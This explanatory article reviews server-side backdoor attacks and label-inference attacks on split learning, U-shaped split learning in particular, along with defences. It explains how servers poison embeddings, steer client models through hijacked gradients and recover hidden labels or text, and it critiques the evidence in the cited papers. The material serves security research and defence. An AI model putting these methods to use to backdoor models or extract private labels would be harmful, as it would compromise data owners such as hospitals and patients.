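# Backdoor attacks in split learning when the client keeps its labels from the server

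## How split learning works and where the labels stay

Split learning trains one neural network on two machines. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list. One party, the client, runs some of the layers next to its own data, and another party, the server, runs the rest. The client's data, such as photographs or patient records, stays with the client, and the machines exchange only the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed the method in *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, with health care and finance in mind.

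Training also needs labels, which are the correct answers, such as the diagnosis for a scan. The client sends its labels to the server in the simplest form of split learning but keeps them in the U-shaped form. This choice affects privacy and also backdoor attacks, in which an attacker trains a model to give a chosen wrong answer whenever a certain mark appears in the input. Attackers usually plant a backdoor by tampering with training examples and their labels, so a server that sees neither seems badly placed to do it. Researchers have been testing how far that is true since 2023.

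### Why split a network

Hospitals are the usual example. A small hospital or screening centre may not collect enough images to train a good model, and privacy law and patient consent restrict what it can send elsewhere. Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) proposed versions of the method for this situation in *Split learning for health*. The gain from pooling data can be large. Gupta and Raskar divided CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, among ten clients. A network trained on one client's share classified 72.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 92.5% for a network trained on all ten shares.

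Federated learning, the better-known alternative, also leaves the data in place. Every client trains a full copy of the network and sends its changes to a server, which averages them. This is a lot of computation for a phone or a clinic's desktop computer. In split learning, the client runs only the first few layers. For one common image network with 100 clients, Vepakomma and colleagues put the computation at 29.4 teraflops per client under federated learning and about 0.15 under split learning. Split learning does not always send less data, however. In another of their set-ups, it sent 6 GB per client with 100 clients, compared with 3 GB for federated learning, but half as much as federated learning with 500 clients.

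Model quality does not seem to suffer. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* (2023) compared the two methods on five health datasets and reported similar results. Because split learning saves computation, it is also used with large language models. A firm may want to adapt a model with billions of parameters to its own documents but lack the hardware and not want to upload the documents. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work.

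### A training step with shared labels

Each input x has a label y. The client runs the first layers of the network, called the head (f_c), and the server runs the layers after the cut (f_s). One step of label-sharing split learning, which many papers call "vanilla" split learning, takes two messages.

The client feeds x through the head to get the embedding e = f_c(x), a list of numbers that much of the literature calls "smashed data". The client sends e and y to the server. The server feeds e through its own layers to get the prediction f_s(e), then compares the prediction with y using a loss function. The loss L is a single number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

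The calculation then runs backwards. For each adjustable number in its layers, the server computes the gradient, which is the rate at which L changes as that number changes, and shifts the number in the direction that lowers L. The server also computes ∂L/∂e, the gradient at the cut, and sends it to the client, which uses it to compute the gradients for its head and adjust that too. In practice x is a batch of examples, and the step repeats many thousands of times.

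Splitting a network does not change what it learns. Running f_c and then f_s is the same as running the whole network, and the chain rule lets the backward pass stop at any layer and resume from there. Gupta and Raskar made this argument and tested it on CIFAR-10, where their split network reached 92.43% accuracy, against 92.45% for the same network on one machine. A client that trains on tampered data will therefore corrupt a split network in the same way as an ordinary one.

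### A training step when the client keeps the labels

Labels can be as sensitive as the data. In a medical model, the label may be the patient's disease. Liu and colleagues explain that the problem is worse for language models because they learn to predict the next word. Their labels are therefore the training text itself, shifted by one place, so a client that sends them to the server reveals the text.

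To keep the labels from the server, Gupta and Raskar (2018) proposed placing the network's last layers on the client as well, so that the data follows a U-shaped path from client to server and back. This divides the network into a head f_c on the client, a backbone f_s on the server, and a tail f_l on the client. The symbols come from *Dullahan* (Pu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which calls this arrangement "without-label-sharing", and the names head, backbone and tail come from *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025). The backbone usually contains most of the layers, so the server still does most of the computation.

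One step takes four messages:

1. The client computes e = f_c(x) and sends e to the server.
2. The server computes o = f_s(e) and sends o to the client.
3. The client computes the prediction f_l(o) and the loss L between that prediction and y. It adjusts the tail and sends ∂L/∂o to the server.
4. The server uses ∂L/∂o to adjust the backbone, computes ∂L/∂e and sends it to the client, which adjusts the head.

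The server never receives x, y, the prediction or the loss. It can train its layers without them because the chain rule needs only what arrives from the next layer up. For the backbone's parameters, written θ_s, the gradient is

∂L/∂θ_s = ∂L/∂o · ∂o/∂θ_s

and the server can compute the last factor on its own. The label enters only through ∂L/∂o. That is still a route by which it can leak: Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, inferred the hidden labels of CIFAR-10 images with over 98% accuracy from what a U-shaped server sees.

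The extra privacy requires more bandwidth. Liu and colleagues say the U-shape doubles the traffic of a training step because embeddings and gradients cross the network twice. The traffic exactly doubles when o and e are the same size, as they normally are in a language model.

The client still depends on the server after training. Gupta and Raskar required the server to keep some of the parameters needed for prediction. To classify a new image in the U-shaped case, the client must send e to the server and wait for o, and it has no copy of the backbone to inspect.

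### Several clients, and a pilot in American health care

With more than one client, the original method has them take turns training. In Gupta and Raskar's algorithm, a client that is about to train asks the server which client trained last and loads that client's weights, either from an encrypted file on a server or directly from the other client. It then trains on its own data, and the next client starts from the resulting weights. In the U-shaped arrangement, as Rieger and colleagues describe it, each client passes both its head and its tail to the next client, while the backbone stays on the server and continues to change. Each client therefore starts from weights that earlier clients have influenced, which makes it harder to defend the model against a malicious client. Later variants let clients train in parallel, and some of these average the clients' layers from time to time, as federated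 learning does.

Much of the evidence on split learning comes from experiments on benchmark images in which a single laboratory runs both the clients and the server, but there has been at least one serious trial outside the laboratory. The US government's health-technology office, ONC, set up a project to test split learning on the records of three health information exchanges, organisations that pass patient data between clinicians, laboratories and public health agencies. ONC's *Using Machine Learning Techniques to Enable Health Information Exchange* dates the project from 2021 to 2024. Such exchanges together receive data from more than 60% of US hospitals, but researchers rarely get to use it. ONC's *An Innovative Program to Expand the Use of HIE Data* attributes this partly to differing technical and privacy requirements, which often vary because states set their own.

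Elineni, Muir and colleagues (2025) reported in *Breaking Barriers, Not Privacy* that the three exchanges jointly trained a model without sharing sensitive patient data, and called the results preliminary. The model covered five comorbidities, using coded records, laboratory values and clinical notes. Its precision was 0.8, meaning about four in five of its positive findings were correct, and its recall was 0.74, meaning it found about three quarters of the true cases. Each batch sent about 2 kilobytes over the internet, whereas moving a whole model would have taken gigabytes. Strict data clauses kept the research team at the central server from looking at any patient data, so the team needed analysts inside the exchanges to help find and correct mapping errors.

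Elineni and colleagues describe their privacy decisions as "semi-honest" in their slides. In security research, the term means that every party follows the agreed procedure but may try to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A server that plants a backdoor violates that assumption. The team listed "attack-vector testing" among its future plans.

### When the parties hold different features

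In the setups described so far, each client has complete examples of its own, as when two hospitals treat different patients. In vertical split learning, several parties hold different facts about the same people. Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, give the example of a bank and an online shop that build a credit-scoring model together. Vepakomma and colleagues use the example of a radiology centre and a pathology laboratory with the same patients. Each party runs its own head on its own features and sends the embedding to a server, which joins the embeddings, runs the remaining layers and computes the loss. The server needs the labels to compute the loss, but the clients that hold features don't see them. In U-shaped split learning, the labels are hidden from the server instead. Papers on both settings describe attackers without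 labels, but the attacker is a client in vertical split learning and the server in U-shaped split learning.

### What a backdoor is, and who could plant one

Suppose a firm trains a face-recognition model to control its doors. An attacker makes the model identify anyone as the head of security when the picture has a small white square in one corner. The model still identifies people correctly in pictures without the square, so the firm finds nothing wrong in its ordinary tests. The square is the trigger and the head of security is the target class. Pu and colleagues use face recognition to illustrate the danger and trace the white corner block to BadNets, early work showing how an attacker could implant such behaviour through training data.

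Rieger and colleagues write the definition as a function. If F is the clean model and F* the backdoored one, then F*(x) is the target class when x contains the trigger, and F*(x) = F(x) when it does not. This definition leads to two measurements. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Main-task accuracy is the share of clean inputs that it classifies correctly. An attacker needs both to be high, because a model that answered "head of security" to every picture would have an ASR of 100%, but users would soon discard it for misclassifying clean inputs.

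The attack success rate (ASR) also depends on which inputs are tested. Rieger and colleagues count an input as triggered only if the clean model would have put it in a class other than the target. Without that restriction, an accurate ten-class model unaffected by the trigger would still have an ASR of about 10%, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class (assuming classes of equal size).

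The usual recipe for a backdoor is short. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training inputs, changes their labels to the target class and lets training run as normal. The network learns its main task from the untouched examples and learns from the others that the trigger means the target class. There are "clean-label" versions that leave the labels as they are, but even these require the attacker to alter training inputs. What each party in split learning could contribute to the recipe depends on where it sits:

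| Party | Can add a trigger to training inputs | Can change labels | Layers it runs | Computes the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-sharing: client | Yes | Yes, before sending them | Head | No |
| Label-sharing: server | No | Yes, after receiving them | All the rest | Yes |
| U-shaped: client | Yes | Yes | Head and tail | Yes |
| U-shaped: server | No | No | Backbone | No |
| Vertical: client with features only | Yes, in its own features | No | Its own head | No |
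| Vertical: server with the labels | No, unless it also holds features | Yes | All the rest | Yes |

A client in the label-sharing or the U-shaped arrangement can follow the recipe unchanged, and the U-shaped client can also tamper with the loss. The label-sharing server has the labels but not the inputs. The U-shaped server has neither, and it cannot run its own picture through the client's head to see the resulting embedding. It has the backbone, which is most of the network, and every e and ∂L/∂o that the client has sent. It also produces the o and ∂L/∂e that the client receives, and the client cannot directly check whether the server computed them honestly.

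## The first server-side attacks, which used the clients' labels (2023 to 2025)

In split learning, the server chooses the gradients that the client's head learns from, although it cannot add a trigger to the client's images. Between 2023 and 2025, three research groups tried to plant backdoors from the server, mainly in label-sharing split learning. The first group concluded that such attacks hardly work, but the other two reported success rates above 90%.

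### Two designs that mostly failed

Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) made the first attempt at a server-side attack in *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*. Their assumptions favoured the attacker, who controlled the server and knew the structure of the client's head, though not its weights. The attacker also had their own labelled images, as many as each client had and from the same distribution. The trigger was a block of 8 × 8 random pixels on images only 28 or 32 pixels wide.

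Their first design is the surrogate client. The server secretly runs a second head with the same structure as the client's and trains it on its own images, half of which are poisoned. At each step the server computes one loss from the honest client's embeddings and labels, L_client, and another from the surrogate's, L_poison. It then combines them:

L = α · L_client + (1 − α) · L_poison

Both heads receive gradients from this combined loss. Tajalli and colleagues tried values of α down to 0.04, which puts 96% of the weight on the poisoned data. They hoped the gradients would carry the backdoor into the client's head. But L_poison does not depend on the client's embedding, so if the server differentiates L in the ordinary way, the gradient at the client's cut is the honest gradient multiplied by α. The poisoned data can then influence the client's head only indirectly, by changing the server's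 layers.

The second design tampers with the client's embeddings directly, using an autoencoder, which in this case is a network that turns one embedding into another. It has four steps:

1. The server trains two complete copies of the split network on its own data, one with clean images and one with triggered images.
2. It runs each clean image through the first copy and the triggered version through the second. Where the backdoor works, it stores the two embeddings as a pair.
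3. It trains the autoencoder to turn the clean embedding of each pair into the triggered one.
4. During the real training, it passes a random half of the client's embeddings through the autoencoder before they enter its own layers, and sends the resulting gradients to the client.

Tajalli and colleagues tested both designs with three network architectures, one to seven clients, and three positions for the cut. They used CIFAR-10, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale images of clothing). The surrogate client did best on MNIST, where it reached an ASR of 100% with three clients and a head of one convolutional layer. Its best result on Fashion-MNIST was 78.6%, with one client and the same head. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.7% with the StripNet architecture, again with the earliest cut. Most other settings on these two datasets gave poor results, and the attack rarely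 worked on the ResNet9 architecture.

Moving the cut deeper usually hurt the attack. With LeNet, a small, old image network, the ASR on MNIST passed 90% in some cases at the first two cuts, but the attack failed completely at the third. The first two cuts differ little because the second adds only a pooling layer, which shrinks the image, to the client's side. The third adds another convolutional layer. More clients often hurt the attack too, but the attacker also had fewer images in those runs (6,250 with seven clients, compared with 25,000 with one).

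The autoencoder did worse, with an attack success rate close to zero in most settings, though main-task accuracy barely changed. Tajalli and colleagues concluded that split learning is "highly resistant" to these attacks.

They offered an explanation based on the chain rule. In a network with one neuron per layer, the gradient for a weight in the client's last layer is proportional to g · a, where g is the gradient that arrives from the server and a is the output of the layer below. The server chooses g, but a comes from the client's clean image. To produce the update that a poisoned client would make, the server would have to multiply g by a′/a, where a′ is the output for the triggered image, but it has access to neither a nor a′. The same problem occurs at every layer down to the input.

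Tajalli and colleagues suggested that the attack worked on MNIST because a trigger on such simple images passes through a shallow head more or less intact, even if the head was never trained on it. The server's layers, which were trained on poisoned embeddings, then recognise it. Some further experiments support this. Handwritten letters gave almost the same results as digits. The attack still failed when Fashion-MNIST was cut to five classes, so the number of classes was not the obstacle, and cutting MNIST to 10,000 training images did not weaken the attack. A smaller trigger of 4 × 4 pixels reached an ASR of no more than 30% even on MNIST. When Tajalli and colleagues retrained only the final layer on clean digits, the successful backdoor's ASR fell from 100% to 57%.

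Both designs depend on the client's labels, which the server needs to compute L_client in the first and the training loss in the second. Tajalli and colleagues assumed throughout that the server has the labels and did not test a version without them.

Their conclusion was broader than their evidence. The chain-rule argument shows that the server cannot copy a poisoned client's updates one by one. It doesn't rule out the server getting a backdoored head another way, or attacking without changing the head. The later attacks used both possibilities.

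### Steering the client's head with gradients

The first of these routes comes from an attack on privacy. In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) wanted to recover a client's private images from its embeddings. In their feature-space hijacking attack, the server abandons the agreed task and trains three networks, using public images of the same kind as the client's. A pilot network turns images into embeddings, and an inverse network turns those embeddings back into images. The third network, a discriminator D, learns to give values near 1 to the pilot's embeddings and near 0 to the client's. The server then sends the client the gradient of log(1 − D(e)), where e is the client's embedding. This loss falls as D(e) rises, so the client's head learns to produce embeddings like the pilot's, which the inverse network can turn back into images. Adequate reconstructions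 took about 1,000 training steps for handwritten digits and about 3,000 for photographs of faces. The public images need no labels, and Pasquini and colleagues say that the attack works identically when the client keeps its labels.

Fangchao Yu of Wuhan University and his colleagues adapted the method to backdoors in *How to backdoor split learning* (2023). In their server-side attack, the server makes the client's head imitate a model that already responds to a trigger. The server first trains this surrogate head, which they call a shadow model, on clean and triggered images. An auxiliary model helps push the embeddings of the two kinds of image further apart, which makes the client's head more sensitive to the trigger later. The server then uses gradients to pull the client's head towards the surrogate. In the abstract, they claim high attack accuracy with no loss on the main task.

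Xi, Peng and Tang (2025), in *IBAS*, write that both the backdoor and the main task in this design depend on the server's public images, and that main-task accuracy suffers badly if there are too few. Liu and colleagues list the attack under servers that have no labels. That is plausible for the steering itself, since a discriminator compares embeddings and doesn't use labels. But neither group mentions an experiment in which the client withheld its labels, or says whether the server also used the client's labels to protect the main task.

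### Steal, finetune, implant

The Wuhan group designed its second attack to work with much less data. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, call it SFI after its three stages. The client has images x, labels y and a head f_c. The server has layers f_s, its own images x′ and labels y′, and a surrogate head h. Some of the images x′ carry the trigger, and their labels are set to the target class.

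1. **Steal.** The client and the server train normally, minimising L(f_s(f_c(x)), y). Each time a client finishes its turn, the server freezes f_s and trains the surrogate head on its own images, minimising L(f_s(h(x′)), y′).
2. **Finetune.** The surrogate head is still worse than the client's at this point, so the server trains h and f_s together on its own images. The client takes no part.
3. **Implant.** The server freezes h and f_s and trains a discriminator to tell the embeddings of h from those of f_c. It sends the client gradients that make f_c imitate h, as in feature-space hijacking. It also sends gradients of the main-task loss, L(f_s(f_c(x)), y).

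The first stage makes a small dataset sufficient. A few hundred images would not normally train a good head, but the surrogate head is trained to work with f_s, which has already learned a great deal from the clients' data. In the first two stages, the server also trains an auxiliary model to separate clean from triggered embeddings, as in the group's earlier attack. The auxiliary model raised the ASR on MNIST by about eight percentage points.

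The third stage includes the main-task loss to avoid suspicion. Yu and colleagues argue that plain hijacking would erase what the client's head had learned, so accuracy would drop sharply when the attack began. They call their server "semi-honest", although it does not send the agreed gradients.

They tested SFI on a network called ResNet18 with ten clients. The trigger was a white square. These are the results with the cut after the network's first residual block (a small group of layers):

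| Dataset | Server's own images | Main-task accuracy without the attack | Main-task accuracy with the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 99.1% | 94.3% | 92.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 750 or 1,250 | 92.6% | 87.5% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 93.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 56.1% | 51.4% | 91.2% |

Fashion-MNIST has two figures because the paper gives 750 images in its introduction and 1,250 in its list of settings. Only 50 to 100 of the server's images carried the trigger. When Yu and colleagues moved the cut earlier, so that the client ran fewer layers, the ASR fell on all four datasets, to between 86.8% and 95.5%. Tajalli and colleagues had found the opposite. Yu and colleagues suggest that a larger head has more room to encode the trigger, which makes sense for an attack that trains the head to respond to it.

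These results are much stronger than those of 2023, but they overstate the attack's effectiveness in some ways. The server's images came from the same collection as the clients', which a real attacker could rarely arrange. The averages also include some weak results, such as an ASR of only 52% for one pair of original and target classes in CIFAR-10. The attack was less successful and less stable when the clients held different mixtures of classes, as hospitals or firms probably would.

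On the main task, the share of misclassified MNIST digits rose from 0.9% to 5.7%, and that of CIFAR-10 images nearly doubled, from 6.1% to 11.8%. Yu and colleagues describe the effect as limited, but it looks larger in terms of errors. A client would probably notice the change on MNIST if it knew what accuracy to expect. Otherwise it might not, especially because, as Pasquini and colleagues point out, clients in split learning rely on the server to tell them how well the model is doing.

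In SFI, the server needs the client's labels, y, for normal training in the Steal stage and for the main-task loss in the Implant stage (see the formulas above). The discriminator losses use no labels. Liu and colleagues class SFI, like the earlier attack, as an attack for servers without labels, but this does not match the method that Yu and colleagues describe. Yu and colleagues did not test SFI with a server that lacked the labels, so their success rates do not apply to U-shaped split learning.

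### Replacing embeddings and labels on the server

Xi and colleagues dropped the discriminator, partly because clients may be able to detect gradients that have little to do with the agreed task. Their attack, IBAS, is closer to ordinary data poisoning, except that the server poisons embeddings instead of images.

The server first needs to know what embedding the client's head would produce for a triggered image, so it trains a surrogate head, which Xi and colleagues call a parrot model. After each epoch, or full pass through the training data, the server freezes its own layers and trains the parrot on public images with the same loss function as the main task. This resembles the Steal stage of SFI, except that the images are clean. Because the parrot has to work with the same server layers as the client's head, its embeddings should resemble the client's.

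The attack does not require the server to know how many layers the client runs. The server trains several parrots of increasing depth and compares their losses. The loss falls with each added layer until the parrot is as deep as the client's head, and then levels off. The server chooses the shallowest parrot on this plateau.

From the eleventh epoch, the server adds the trigger to its public images and runs them through the parrot. In each batch of 32 it replaces one of the client's embeddings with a triggered one and changes the corresponding label to the target class t. The loss for a batch of N embeddings is then

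L = −(1/N) · [ Σ_replaced log p_i(t) + Σ_untouched log p_j(y_j) ]

where p_i(t) is the probability that the network gives to class t for the i-th embedding. The first sum teaches the backdoor and the second teaches the main task.

Xi and colleagues present this as a way to push the client's head towards the backdoor, but the attack could work even if the head learned nothing about the trigger. If the parrot's embedding of a triggered image is close to the one the client's head would produce, server layers that assign the parrot's embedding to class t will usually assign the client's to t as well. The server can therefore keep the backdoor in its own layers, and the objection from the chain rule no longer applies. The results fit this reading. When the client ran three convolutional layers, the ASR with a simple patch trigger was 14% with a one-layer parrot and 94% with a two-layer parrot.

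The server needs the client's labels for the second sum and for the ten epochs of normal training before the attack. It also has to be able to overwrite them for the first sum.

Xi and colleagues tested IBAS on CIFAR-10, with 40,000 images for the client and 10,000 public images for the server. They also ran the earlier attacks on the same task. Without any attack, main-task accuracy was 87.2%. With the patch trigger from BadNets they obtained these results:

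| Attack | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data poisoning | 86.2% | 99.1% |
| Surrogate client (Tajalli and colleagues) | 80.4% | 11.9% |
| Autoencoder (Tajalli and colleagues) | 10.5% | 92.4% |
| SFI (Yu and colleagues) | 38.7% | 83.8% |
| IBAS | 86.2% | 96.9% |

IBAS works almost as well as poisoning the training images directly. Its ASR was lower for triggers that are harder to see, at 84.3% for one that blends a second pattern into the image and 77.9% for one that slightly warps the image. Xi and colleagues report that the ASR stayed near 90% across various settings with only 2,000 public images, and that it remained high when the server replaced just one embedding in 128.

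The tables in the IBAS paper are inconsistent, so its figures need some caution. For what seems to be the same set-up, one table gives the ASR with the patch trigger as 96.9% and another as 86.9%. For the blended trigger, the figures are 84.3% and 71.8%. These differences are too large to be rounding errors, though either set of figures would still indicate a serious backdoor.

The figures for the older attacks are harder to interpret. The autoencoder's ASR of 92.4% came with 10.5% accuracy on ten classes, which is little better than guessing, so the model may simply have been putting nearly everything in the target class. The same may be true of SFI with the warping trigger, which reached an ASR of 100% with main-task accuracy of exactly 10%. These results also contradict the original papers. Tajalli and colleagues found that the autoencoder left accuracy almost intact and planted no backdoor,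 and Yu and colleagues reported 88.2% accuracy for SFI on CIFAR-10, compared with 38.7% in Xi and colleagues' experiments. Differences in the network version and the amount of data may account for some of the gap. Xi and colleagues were also comparing rival methods with their own, so theirs is not a neutral replication.

Their server had all of the client's labels in every experiment. When Pu and colleagues published Dullahan in 2024, they knew of no earlier server-side backdoor attack on a network whose client kept its labels from the server.

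## What the server loses without labels, and what it can infer

The surrogate client, SFI and IBAS all relied on the client's labels, which the server in U-shaped split learning never receives. But the client still has to send the server gradients, which depend on the labels.

### What the server has and what it lacks

| Item | Does a U-shaped server have it? |
|---|---|
| Embedding e | Yes, from the client |
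| Backbone f_s and its output o | Yes, it runs the backbone |
| Gradient ∂L/∂o | Yes, from the client |
| Gradient ∂L/∂e | Yes, it computes this |
| Inputs x and labels y | No |
| Weights of the head f_c and the tail f_l | No |
| Predictions and the loss L | No |

The server also has some background knowledge. Zhu and colleagues point out that the two parties must agree on the task and the network's structure before training, so the server can collect data of the same kind. With a language model, the server may know much more. *Gradient Mirage* (Miao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the server knows the weights that fine-tuning started from, since these are often public or come from the server itself. The client must also tell the server which positions in each text are padding, which reveals the text's length.

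The usual backdoor attack does not work without y and f_l. The server can still replace an embedding with a triggered one, as in IBAS, but the client computes the loss with the true label. If the original image shows a cat, the gradient trains the backbone to treat the trigger as a sign of a cat. Over many batches the trigger appears with every class, so the network does not learn to link it to any one of them.

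The server also can't compute a loss towards the target class, because that loss depends on the probability the tail assigns to that class. It can't measure its attack success rate either, because running a triggered image through a surrogate head and the backbone gives only the backbone's output o, not a prediction. The client sees the loss at every step, so it doesn't have to rely on the server to report how training is going.

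Inferred labels would remove the first obstacle. If the server knew which embeddings in a batch belonged to the target class, it could replace some of them with triggered embeddings of other classes. The client's own loss would then train the network to link the trigger to the target class, which would have the same effect as IBAS without changing a label. This idea follows from the training procedure, but it is untested. The server also has to choose which embeddings to replace before it sends o, but it receives ∂L/∂o only afterwards. A method that infers labels from gradients would therefore help only if the server could recognise the same example in a later epoch.

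### How a gradient reveals a label

Suppose the tail is one linear layer, a matrix W with one row of weights per class. It turns o into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities p that add up to 1. The loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Let y be a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is p − y, and the chain rule gives

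∂L/∂o = Wᵀ(p − y)

For example, take three classes and let W have the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). If o is about (0.83, 0.14), the tail predicts p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The gradient depends on which class is the true one:

| True class | p − y | ∂L/∂o |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (−0.4, 0.3, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.2) |
| 2 | (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) | (0.5, −0.8) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) | (1.5, 1.2) |

A server that knew W could compute p from o, work out all three gradients and see which one the client had sent. A server without W can still look for groups among the gradients. Each gradient equals Wᵀp − w_y, where w_y is the row of W for the true class. Early in training, p is similar for every image, so the gradients form one tight group per class. As p varies more between images, the groups spread out. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (2025) gives the same general reason for label leakage in U-shaped split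 learning, which is that the gradients depend on the difference between the predicted and actual labels.

When one class is rare, the server may be able to infer the labels from the length of the gradient alone. Suppose one scan in ten shows a disease and a half-trained model gives every scan a 10% chance of showing it. The error p − y is 0.1 on a healthy scan and −0.9 on a diseased one, so the gradient is nine times as long for the diseased scan. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit* (2023), tested such an attack on advertising data in which about 10% of clicks led to a purchase. The attack inferred the purchases with high accuracy, but they chose the best threshold using the true labels, which a real attacker would not have.

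A deeper tail makes the labels harder to infer. The formula still holds at the last layer, but the gradient then passes back through the tail's other layers, which change it differently for each input.

### Clustering and gradient matching

Clustering, which sorts data into groups without using labels, is a simple way to exploit these patterns. Liu and Lyu proposed a clustering attack on split learning in 2022. Kariyappa and Qureshi applied K-means, a standard clustering method, to embeddings alone as a baseline. It did well on simple images such as Fashion-MNIST, and improved as the network learned to separate the classes. It seems to have recovered about 67% of the labels on CIFAR-10, judging by the margin they report between their attack and the next best.

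A U-shaped server might do better by clustering o instead of e. The tail has to classify o with only a few layers, so a well-trained backbone must already have largely separated the classes.

Kariyappa and Qureshi's own attack, ExPLoit, also uses the gradients. In vertical split learning, the attacker holds the features and wants the label holder's labels. It follows the training procedure honestly and records each embedding z it sends and the gradient ∇L it receives. The server in U-shaped split learning could record o and ∂L/∂o in the same way.

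After collecting these pairs, the attacker replays the training with a surrogate network in place of the label holder's layers. It also gives every example a surrogate label y′, which is a list of adjustable class probabilities. Both start out random. The attacker runs z through the surrogate network to get a prediction p′ and computes ∇L′, the gradient that y′ would have produced. It then adjusts the network and the labels together to minimise

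E‖∇L − ∇L′‖ + λ_ce · E[H(y′, p′)]/H(P) + λ_p · KL(P‖P′)

The first term is small when the surrogate gradients match the real ones. H(y′, p′), the cross-entropy between the surrogate label and the prediction, is small when y′ puts nearly all its weight on one class and the network predicts that class. Dividing by H(P), the entropy of the true class proportions P, keeps this term comparable across datasets. The last term penalises surrogate labels whose overall proportions, P′, differ from P. The attacker must therefore know the number of classes and roughly how common each one is.

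Kariyappa and Qureshi tested ExPLoit after ten epochs of split training, with the label holder running two fully connected layers. It recovered 99.5% of the labels on CIFAR-10, 94.4% on CIFAR-100 and 80.6% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On CIFAR-100, it recovered only 30.7% after one epoch, because the surrogate network is fixed while the real layers are still changing quickly. It recovered 65.7% on the same dataset when the label holder also ran three residual blocks. Removing the H and KL terms cut accuracy to 20.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 99.8% to 27.8% on Fashion-MNIST, but hardly changed it on CIFAR-10.

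These figures measure how well the attack groups the examples. To learn which class a group represents, the attacker needs an example with a known label, or classes of clearly different sizes. A party that holds the features can also look at its own images, but the server in U-shaped split learning has only embeddings. If any wrong class would do, the server could choose a group without knowing which class it represents, but it would need to know the class to target a particular one, such as the head of security.

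### Training a substitute for the tail

A surrogate tail solves both the naming and timing problems. Zhu and colleagues presented SDAR, an attack that uses one, at the NDSS security conference in 2025. Their server is semi-honest and does its extra work in private. It needs images x′ with labels y′ from the same domain as the client's data, but none of the client's own examples.

After each ordinary training step, the server freezes the backbone and trains a surrogate head f̂_c and a surrogate tail f̂_l on its own images. For the surrogate head, it minimises

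L(f̂_l(f_s(f̂_c(x′))), ỹ′) − λ log D(f̂_c(x′))

where D is a discriminator that gives values near 1 to the client's embeddings and near 0 to the surrogate's. The second part pushes the surrogate head to produce embeddings that look like the client's. The surrogate tail learns from the first part only. To infer the client's labels, the server runs f̂_l on o. It can do this before it returns o to the client, and the answers come with class names because the auxiliary images had them.

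The server deliberately adds noise to the labels ỹ′ by replacing each of its own labels, with a probability between 10% and 40%, with a random one. The probability depends on the dataset and network. Without this noise, the surrogate tail fits the server's images too closely and works poorly on the client's. In the worst case, label accuracy fell below that of random guessing.

Zhu and colleagues tested U-shaped networks whose tail was a pooling layer and one fully connected layer. These are the label accuracies with ResNet-20 at their main experiment's deepest cut, compared with PCAT, an earlier attack that trains similar surrogates without a discriminator:

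| Dataset | Number of classes | SDAR | PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98.7% | 15.5% |
| STL-10 | 10 | 96.2% | 18.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 73.8% | 2.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 37.2% | 1.0% |

The results with ten classes are easily good enough for the replacement attack described above. With 200 classes, many of the inferred labels would be wrong, but the server would only need to recognise the target class.

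The set-up favoured the server, which had as many images as the client, drawn from the same collection. Zhu and colleagues report that in label-sharing split learning the attack still recovered recognisable images with 5% as much data, but they do not give label accuracies for a U-shaped server with so little. They also chose the noise level and λ by comparing results across several settings. A real server could judge the quality of the images it reconstructs, but it would have no true labels to check its guesses against.

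Inferring labels can take less work with language models, because the server may already have a close copy of the tail. Miao and colleagues tested a 2024 attack called BiSR(b), in which the server substitutes the tail's original weights for the client's fine-tuned ones. It then adjusts a guess at the label sequence until the resulting gradient matches the one from the client. In the tests, the client kept six layers at the start of the network and five at the end. Across three models and three datasets, the recovered text scored at least 0.98 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap that reaches 1 when two texts match completely. The server can attack each text in a batch separately because each has its own gradient in ∂L/∂o, whereas in federated learning the server usually gets one gradient for the whole batch.

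Besides inferring labels, a malicious server could use a good surrogate tail to compute a loss towards any target class and to estimate how often the model assigns triggered inputs to that class.

### Protecting the labels, and the cost

The client can alter the gradient before sending it. Kariyappa and Qureshi limited each gradient's length to 1 and added random noise. On Fashion-MNIST, this reduced ExPLoit's accuracy by 51.8% and the network's test accuracy by 2.26%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's accuracy by 79% but test accuracy by 38%, a loss few clients would accept.

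The defence that Miao and colleagues propose, Gradient Mirage, separates what the client learns from what it sends:

1. The client computes the loss over all the words and uses it to train the tail. It keeps this gradient to itself.
2. It computes another loss over a changing subset of the words and multiplies each word's contribution by a random factor between 1,500 and 2,000.
3. It replaces the direction of the resulting gradient with a random one that leans only slightly towards the original, keeps the length the same, and sends the result to the server.
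4. When ∂L/∂e comes back, the client divides it by 1,750, the average factor, before updating the head.

An attacker who tries to match this gradient searches for labels that would produce it under the ordinary loss, but such labels may not exist. The table shows the results at the stronger of the two noise settings in their main comparison. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so higher perplexity means lower quality.

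| Model | ROUGE-L of the recovered text | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.11 to 0.21 | 0 to 0.5% |
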